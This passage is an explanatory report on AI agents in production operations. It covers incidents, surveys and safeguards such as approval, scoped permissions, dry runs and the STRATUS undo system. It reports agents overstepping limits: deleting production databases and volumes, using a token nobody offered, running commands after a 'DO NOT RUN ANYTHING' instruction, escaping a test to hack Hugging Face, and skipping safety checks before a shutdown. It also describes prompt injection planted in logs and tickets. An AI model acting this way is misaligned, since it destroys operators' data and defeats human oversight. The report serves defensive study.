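In a published reply, Amazon attributed the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration of its own. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

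Amazon explained how the deletion was possible but not why it happened. A misconfigured role does not delete anything until a person or program uses it, and Amazon did not say in its reply that a person chose to delete the environment. Its point about scale is sound, because the Kiro outage was minor compared with an AWS outage in October 2025 that lasted 15 hours and took many customers' apps offline, including ChatGPT.

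The two sides also dispute the other outage. Three employees said it involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant. Amazon first said the outage did not affect any "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the fault was in an internal system.

### Bad advice at Amazon's online shop

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices for six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

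Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon does not say whether this was the six-hour outage. Its reply covers only that week's outages, while the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, so it does not show how many of the earlier incidents involved AI.

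A person made the change in this case, so the agent did not need access to production to contribute to an outage. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* mentions a similar event at Meta, where an engineer caused a security breach by following an agent's advice.

Accounts of Amazon's response also differ. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff the company would add "controlled friction" to releases affecting the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Both accounts can be right if the added checks depend on which system a change affects, not on whether AI helped to write it.

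### Agents that broke into other organisations' systems

Two accidents in the summer of 2026 involved outside organisations. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that in June an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal, including non-public files. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) says these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model.

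These cases are weak evidence about how an operations agent would behave in normal use, because neither agent was repairing a service and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards in its test. They do show that models newer than those of early 2026 can still get around an obstacle by using access that nobody had offered them, as the agent in the PocketOS case did.

### How small mistakes became outages

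The three cases in which an agent made the change have a lot in common.

| | PocketOS | Replit | AWS Cost Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's task | Routine work in staging | Building an app | Resolving an issue |
| Why it could reach production | A token with account-wide powers | One database for development and live use | An engineer's overly broad role |
| What it did | Deleted a storage volume | Deleted live records | Chose to delete and recreate an environment |
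| What failed to stop it | Written rules, and no confirmation step | Written warnings | No second approver |
| Time to recover | Over 30 hours | Not stated | 13 hours |

An agent that mistakes production for a test system does harm only if it has permission to change production. At PocketOS, the agent apparently thought it was working on a staging volume. If its token had worked only in staging, the attempt would have failed with an error. Limiting permissions protects less against mistakes by an operations agent, because its job is to change production. It could still change the wrong target there, such as the payment database instead of the order database.

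The damage depends more on the type of action than on the number of mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes. Ten of them restart the wrong service, causing two minutes of disruption each, and one deletes a database that takes 30 hours to recover. The deletion causes 1,800 of the 1,820 minutes of disruption. Much depends on whether an action can be undone. A Railway customer who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but the same deletion through the API took effect at once.

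At PocketOS and Replit, the agents acted on a diagnosis they had not tested. A mismatched credential may only mean that a key has expired, and an empty query result may come from a misspelt table name. The agents could have checked for such explanations with read-only commands. SREGym reports the same problem in its tests, where agents often stopped investigating at the first plausible abnormality.

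An untested diagnosis is more dangerous when an agent can act on it quickly. A person has to find the token, write the command and read it over, and may have second thoughts at any point. An agent can go through these steps before anyone looks at the screen. The nine seconds at PocketOS measure only the deletion itself, which would have been just as fast if a person had sent the command.

An agent can also make an outage worse by repeatedly trying to fix it. In SREGym, one agent made twice as many repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis as after a correct one. Abdelwahab says that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. This is weaker evidence, because it is Railway's general impression and the accounts of these three cases do not show a long series of failed repairs.

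Such attempts can add up. Suppose the online shop's agent has set the connection pool to 50 and overloaded the database. It sees the refused connections, concludes that the service needs more capacity, and doubles the number of copies of the service, which doubles the connections they try to open. An engineer who joins at this point has to undo two changes and fix the original fault, and the graphs no longer show what that fault looked like.

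Written instructions did not prevent the damage at PocketOS or Replit. Crane describes another case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent. An instruction makes a harmful command less likely, but the agent can still run it unless the permissions or the software block it.

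### Hostile text in operational data

An agent can also make a harmful change because an attacker has planted text for it to read. Operations agents read logs, support tickets, code comments and web pages, and people outside the company can write some of this material. For example, a log may record whatever a visitor typed into a form. A language model receives both instructions and data as text and cannot always tell them apart, so it may treat a sentence in a ticket as an instruction from its owner. The attacker doesn't need a password, because the agent already has access to the system. The damage depends mainly on the agent's permissions. An agent that can only read might disclose confidential data or mislead an engineer about the cause of a problem, while one with write access might change a setting or delete something.

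### What a count of accidents leaves out

The largest collection of such cases comes from the data security company Cyera. Its researchers say in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* that they started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and added similar material from other sources. A member of the team lists those sources on DEV Community as GitHub issues, research papers, news reports and developers' discussions. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the resulting 7,246 records, pick out the relevant cases and sort them into groups. This left 344 verified cases of harm to organisations, of which 188 involved production systems.

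Cyera has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a protection product called Agent Guardian, which it launched in the summer of 2026 and promoted with articles about the dangers of AI agents. That doesn't make the cases false, but Cyera has little reason to define "harm" narrowly.

The definition seems to vary. The team member says all 344 cases caused real harm, but a Russian news summary, РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, reports actual damage in 137 cases, 65 of them from deleted data. Deletions may be common in the collection partly because they are dramatic and easy to recognise. If an agent sets a timeout slightly too low and slows a service for a week, the team may never trace the problem to the agent, and even if it does, it is unlikely to write about it.

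The 188 cases are 2.6% of the 7,246 records Cyera collected. This is not an accident rate, which would require the total number of changes agents made, including the uneventful ones, and nobody has counted that total across companies.

Surveys of companies do not solve this problem, because their questions differ so much.

| Survey | Share of organisations | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Trellix, 600 security chiefs | 95% | Any insider incident linked to an AI agent or other autonomous system |
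| Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security | 65% | A cybersecurity incident caused by the use of AI agents |
| Cequence and EMA | 29% | An agent acting outside its intended scope, with measurable business impact |

The Trellix figures come from Help Net Security, the second row from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, and the third from Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. Another 36% of organisations in the Cequence survey had caught an agent's out-of-scope action before it did damage. Security vendors were involved in all three surveys. Each figure counts organisations that had at least one incident, so a company whose agents made one error in a million changes counts the same as one whose agents made one error in ten.

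In the Trellix survey, companies attributed 43% of insider incidents to careless staff, 29% to deliberate abuse and 28% to AI or other autonomous systems. A fair comparison of AI with people also needs the number of changes each made. Suppose people make ten million changes in a year and cause 400 outages, while agents make one million changes and cause 20. The agents cause 2 outages per 100,000 changes and the people cause 4, but a collection of AI accidents would include only the agents' 20 outages. Even the agents' lower rate could mislead if engineers had kept the riskiest changes for themselves.

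Accident reports also leave out accidents that were prevented. There is no accident to report when an agent spots a bad setting before customers notice, when it ends an outage in two minutes that would have lasted an hour, or when an engineer rejects a dangerous proposal. Crane's post about PocketOS had more than 6.8 million views within days, far more than a post about an agent leaving a database intact would have had.

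Large companies could work out the rates from their own records of who or what made each change. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures for mistakes with or without them.

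## Approval, limited permissions and undo

At PocketOS, Replit and AWS, nobody had to approve the harmful command before it ran. Requiring a person's approval is the simplest safeguard, but waiting for it can lengthen an outage, and the person may approve a bad change anyway. Other safeguards restrict what an agent can do or reverse what it has done, but none of them works for every kind of mistake.

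### What approval covers in Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft has loosened its agent's defaults over the past year. In October 2025, Microsoft said that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. In March 2026, Microsoft's documentation still listed approval mode as the default for incident response plans. An agent-wide cap also prevented any plan from running in autonomous mode until the team raised it.

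By June, new plans started in autonomous mode by default, and the agent-wide setting applied only to plans without their own mode. Microsoft's current page lists the same defaults but still recommends approval mode for production incidents. Microsoft says an agent without write permission must ask a person for temporary access in either mode.

Even in approval mode, the agent asks for approval only before Azure infrastructure operations, such as Azure or Kubernetes commands. It can send an email, post in a chat channel or query an outside data source without asking, and an email can't be recalled once it has gone to customers.

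Teams can add rules for individual tools, but the details are easy to get wrong. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* describes "allow", "ask" and "deny" rules. An "ask" rule pauses the agent only in approval mode, because in autonomous mode the software approves the action automatically. An "allow" rule skips approval even in approval mode, and any user can add one for a single conversation. A team that wants a person to approve certain commands in autonomous mode needs a hook, which is a script that runs before the command and can require approval in either mode.

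In August 2026, engineers at Microsoft described a stricter arrangement, in which the agent reads freely, waits for approval before every change, and cannot delete anything. That may be how Microsoft's own teams configure the agent, so customers should check the mode of each response plan instead of relying on the description.

### How often reviewers miss a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

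An automated check, which uses a separate classifier to judge each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both the check and a person would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

Anthropic used these results to justify turning on the automated check by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on somebody else's code and had nothing at stake. An on-call engineer who gets a single request to change production would probably read it more carefully. Anthropic's usage data also suggest this, since users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

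The number of approval requests matters as well as their content. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and compares a system that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. The second submits more actions for review, but its reviewer is more likely to approve a malicious one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core weakness, and Microsoft argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions.

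Damage reports suggest that many people stop reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent's actions to be approved automatically, so they ran without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever code the script contains.

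Letting people write their own permission rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote 140 rules, 114 of which only required the agent to ask them later. Agents using these rules carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and participants had approved 133 of them when asked.

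### What a reviewer needs to see

An approval request usually describes only the next step, which can look harmless. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with the raw invoices.

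Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged six harmful requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
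| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Reviewers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, probably because reviewing was their whole task and half the requests were harmful. An engineer whose agent is nearly always right has less reason to be suspicious.

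For the online shop, a request to "set the connection pool to 50" gives an engineer almost no information to judge it by. The engineer could reject it in seconds if it also included the fact that the pool was 20 until 14:00 and is now 5, that 12 copies with 50 connections each could open 600, and that the database accepts 300.

The request should also show how to reverse the change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends including this information in permission prompts so that people don't treat all actions of the same type as equally risky. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps before the agent acts and lets the reviewer inspect them. If the system can't find any, the reviewer has a good reason to refuse the change.

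### When waiting for approval saves time

Approval delays every repair in order to prevent a few bad ones, and a simple formula compares the two effects. Suppose that approval adds w minutes to each repair. The agent's proposed action is wrong with probability q, a wrong action costs L minutes of extra outage, and the reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones. Approval then saves time on average when:

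q × c × L > w

In an example with invented numbers, approval takes 10 minutes, one action in 50 is wrong (q = 0.02), and the reviewer catches half of the wrong actions (c = 0.5). If a wrong action adds 1,800 minutes, as a 30-hour data recovery would, approval saves an average of 18 minutes per repair, which is more than the 10 minutes it takes. If a wrong action adds 60 minutes, approval saves an average of only 0.6 minutes, so the team would be better off without it. The time saved equals the time spent on approval when a wrong action adds 1,000 minutes.

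The result depends heavily on the reviewer. At the 13.6% rate that Anthropic measured, approval would save only 4.9 minutes even in the 30-hour case, which is less time than approval takes. It would save 27 minutes at the 75.8% rate that reviewers achieved with Hossain's best request.

The approval delay varies just as much. Reviewers in that study typically decided in about half a minute, so most of a ten-minute delay would come from waking the engineer and opening the right screen. If an engineer is already working on the incident and can answer within a minute, requiring approval saves time on average when a wrong action would lengthen the incident by more than 100 minutes.

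Reviewers also reject good repairs, which the formula doesn't include. With Hossain's best request, they rejected 14% of legitimate actions. If each rejection prolonged an outage by 20 minutes, approval would add an average of almost three minutes per good repair.

The formula's biggest omission is harm that can't be measured in minutes. If an agent publishes customers' records or deletes the only copy, the service may be running again within an hour, but the records are still exposed or lost. A team should require approval for actions like these, or block them entirely, whatever the formula's result. The formula also gives equal weight to a minute of total outage and a minute of slight slowness, and it leaves out how being woken every night affects an engineer.

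Few teams know their own q or c. They could estimate c by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request, as Anthropic did, and counting how many reviewers reject it.

### Permissions enforced outside the model

A permission limit works even when the model is wrong and nobody is watching, as long as the agent cannot change the limit. After a year in production, Microsoft's engineers concluded that neither instructions nor controls running in the agent's own environment were enough. They now run the agent's code and tools in a separate virtual machine, and they enforce policy and keep passwords and keys outside it. When a tool needs a credential, a proxy attaches a short-lived one to that request, valid for one destination and one operation. An agent that searched its files for a key, as the one at PocketOS did, would not find these credentials.

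Google applies similar limits. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that agents must have their own identities, separate from those of the engineers who build them, and get access only when they need it. An agent with its own identity cannot inherit an engineer's overly broad role, the problem Amazon says occurred in the Cost Explorer outage. Separate identities also make it clear in the audit log whether a person or an agent made a change.

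Separating read access from write access limits the damage further. AOI, the research system with separate agents for inspection and changes, also has a planning component that cannot run commands. Yang and colleagues report that AOI solved 66.3% of the 86 tasks in AIOpsLab at least once in five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. AOI also stored its findings better, so the separation may not have caused the gain, but it evidently didn't prevent AOI from doing well.

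These limits add little delay, but they do not prevent an agent from taking a permitted action that is a bad idea. Microsoft had instructed its agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down anyway. It had permission to shut the machine down, and the approval policy did not cover the method it used.

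Microsoft is building a guard, separate from the agent, that scores each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence is. If evidence is missing, the action would go to a person. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and has published no results for it.

### Dry runs, canary releases and stop switches

Google requires any system that its agents can change to support dry runs, which predict the effect of a command without carrying it out. Agents send their requests through a control system that does the dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and checks for other actions under way. If an agent asks to move traffic out of a data centre, the control system also checks that the others have enough capacity.

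No single check catches every mistake. Suppose the shop's agent tries to raise the connection pool from 5 to 50 on all 12 copies.

| Safeguard | Effect on the change to 50 |
|---|---|
| Permission to change only the order service | None, because the change is within that permission |
| A cap of 240 on the service's total connections | Blocks it, because the copies could open 600 |
| Dry run | Accepts 50 as a valid value, unless it also adds up the connections |
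| Canary release to one copy | Looks like a success |
| Gradual release with a check after each copy | Stops at the sixth copy at the latest |
| Stop switch | Works once somebody notices the damage |

The canary release is misleading here because the fault appears only when more copies are changed. With one copy allowed 50 connections and the other eleven allowed 5 each, the service can open 105, well within the database's limit of 300, and the changed copy's queue clears quickly. With six copies allowed 50, the service can open 330. A team therefore has to watch shared resources such as the database during a release, as well as the changed copy.

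Each stage also takes time. If the agent waits two minutes after each of the 12 copies, the release takes 24 minutes, during which most customers still have the original problem. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the usual waiting periods to become a bottleneck as the number of changes grows, and want automated checks to evaluate releases faster. Some actions, such as deleting a database, cannot be tried on a small scale first.

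Rate limits slow the damage when an agent repeats a mistake. Anthropic describes an internal case in which its coding agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs on Kubernetes) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check blocked the commands. If it had missed them, a limit of five pods a minute would have given people hours to react.

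Google's engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent action in progress, blocks new ones, or withdraws autonomous permissions across the company. It is useful against a long series of bad changes, but it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its data in nine seconds. Pausing a change halfway can also leave a system in an untested state.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain how these controls work but don't report how many bad changes each one stopped. The long record of gradual releases in ordinary software engineering is a good reason to use them, but nobody has published a production trial of their effect on agents' mistakes.

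### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

STRATUS, the research agent that can reverse its own repairs, has the most precisely defined safeguard of this kind. Its rule, which Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) call transactional no-regression, is that a failed repair must not leave the system worse off than before.

STRATUS measures the state of the system with a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines

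The positive weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each problem counts. A complete crash has infinite severity. Before a repair, STRATUS records the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is the same or lower, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, a separate undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

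The guarantee depends on three assumptions. A single writer means that only one agent can change the system at a time. Faithful undo means that reversing a repair restores exactly the recorded state. Bounded risk means that each repair has a limited number of commands. Under these assumptions, each repair either leaves the severity no higher than before or returns the system to its state before the repair, so a series of repairs can never end at a higher severity than the original failure.

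STRATUS either refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. On Kubernetes, it can often restore a recorded configuration and let the platform change the running system to match.

Chen and colleagues tested undo in STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. STRATUS solved nine problems with undo, three when it retried without undoing its failed attempts, and two when it had only one attempt. Besides limiting damage, undo helped retries succeed by giving each one a clean start. However, the test was small, and the full system averaged about 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt.

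### Where undo falls short

The guarantee covers only the state after each repair. If the severity rises from 15 to 30 during a repair, customers experience the higher severity until the undo. A limit of 20 commands doesn't limit how long the repair takes, because a single command can take several minutes.

The severity score may not reflect serious harm. In Samaddar's demonstration, Microsoft's agent restored an application by reopening its database to the public network. That would clear the alerts and lower the score, so under its rule STRATUS would keep the change despite the security risk. Silencing an alert would also lower the score. And because the rule allows an unchanged score, an agent could leave a series of changes in place that did nothing.

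In a real company, engineers and other software usually change the same systems as the agent. STRATUS's lock applies only to its own agents, so it wouldn't stop an engineer or an automatic scaling tool from making a change during a repair. If the agent then restored an earlier version of a shared settings file, it could erase the engineer's work. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes labelling every write with the task that made it, so that software can reverse one task's writes without touching another's.

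*Atomix* (2026) describes a system for several agents that write at the same time. In a small test with injected faults and a real language model, 90% of its runs ended cleanly, compared with 73% for a method that restores a checkpoint and replays the work. But an older transaction method reached 93%, so the test doesn't show that Atomix is the best choice.

Faithful undo is the hardest assumption to meet. A repair may change a database, a configuration file and an outside web service, and each needs its own method of reversing the change. Where no earlier version exists, the agent has to compensate with a new action, such as refunding a payment. Compensation doesn't erase the original event, since the customer has still seen the charge. There is also no command that can retrieve leaked data.

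Agents often fail to recover from faults even when recovery is possible. *UndoBench* (2026) measured recovery from injected faults on 12 multi-step tasks. Agents recovered in only 47% of the 2,406 cases where they could do the task without a fault. A common difficulty for such systems is that a change succeeds but the confirmation never arrives. An agent that assumes the change failed may make it twice. In a scripted test on two of the tasks, checking the state before retrying prevented the duplicate change in all 40 simulated cases.

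A team should rehearse an undo before relying on it, because a backup that nobody has tried to restore is weak evidence that a deletion can be reversed.

### Which repairs to automate

The case for autonomy is strongest for repairs that are narrow, reversible and frequent, such as restarting one of the shop's 12 copies. A wrong restart removes a twelfth of the capacity only briefly, because the copy comes back by itself. Asking an engineer at 3 a.m. would take longer than the restart. Microsoft's engineers add that if people have to approve every meaningful action, they are still operating the system "one click at a time".

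How often an agent does a task matters because a team needs many runs to measure the error rate. If an agent has made 1,000 restarts without harm, the true rate of harmful restarts is probably below 0.3%, by the same 95% calculation that gives 3% for 100 changes. With a ten-minute delay and a reviewer who catches half the mistakes, approval would save time only if a wrong restart lost the team more than 6,600 minutes, or about four and a half days. A team that moves its database to new servers twice a year will never have such a record for that task.

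Narya showed that a company can test narrow automatic actions in production. But Bilal and colleagues found that the evidence for language-model agents is fairly strong for reading and diagnosis and gets much weaker as the tasks get closer to changing configurations.

Human approval makes most sense for rare, broad or irreversible changes, especially those that affect stored data, access rules or several services at once. In these cases, an engineer may also know something that is not in the telemetry, such as why the security team blocked a connection. Because there are few such changes, the reviewer is less likely to become careless.

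Whether a command needs approval can depend on when it runs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that moving traffic out of one location is normally low-risk but can be dangerous at peak demand. Google's control system therefore considers the time of day, other incidents, current releases and the remaining error budget. If the risk is too high, it requires approval for a request that would otherwise run autonomously.

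### Raising authority and withdrawing it

A team can start by replaying old incidents to the agent, with the outcome hidden, and comparing its proposed repairs with what worked. Google does this every night with recent incidents. It counts a proposed rollback as correct only if the agent names the exact program and version. Replay is safe and takes few resources but, like the benchmarks that use recordings, it can't test the effects of a repair.

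In the next stage, observation, the agent investigates live incidents and records what it would do, while engineers work as usual. This tests the agent on current systems and incomplete data. The team can count the proposals that would have caused harm, including those for false alarms, but can't observe the effects of repairs that nobody made.

The team can then let the agent make one kind of repair on one service, with approval at first. Bilal and colleagues recommend defining, for each level of authority, which tools the agent may use, what evidence it needs, which independent checks apply, how much it may do, and who is responsible for rollback. The shop might first let the agent restore the previous pool size on one copy at a time, during working hours, if total connections stay below 240.

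Microsoft suggests observing the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then switching the kinds that the team always approves to autonomous mode. This rule is convenient, but a perfect approval record may reflect habit, because people approve nearly everything when requests are routine. The period is also too short to show that the agent is reliable. Even if all 15 of its recommendations of one kind in a month are good, its true error rate for that kind could still be as high as 18%. A team should check whether the approved repairs worked, and base the decision to switch on the number of repairs rather than the number of weeks.

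Google advances an agent only for specific situations, and only after sustained, statistically significant success on expert-verified examples. A team would still need a controlled comparison in production, the kind of evidence Zhao and colleagues grade highest, to learn whether the harm from the agent's mistakes outweighs the benefit of its speed.

Withdrawing an agent's authority should be easier than granting it. A team may need to withdraw it after a harmful action, or when a new model version, a redesigned service or a change to the agent's tools may have made the agent's record out of date. The team can return the affected kind of repair to approval mode and replay recent incidents before restoring the agent's authority. Withdrawal has a drawback at night, because requests then go to an on-call engineer who may be asleep and may have had little recent practice making the repair by hand.
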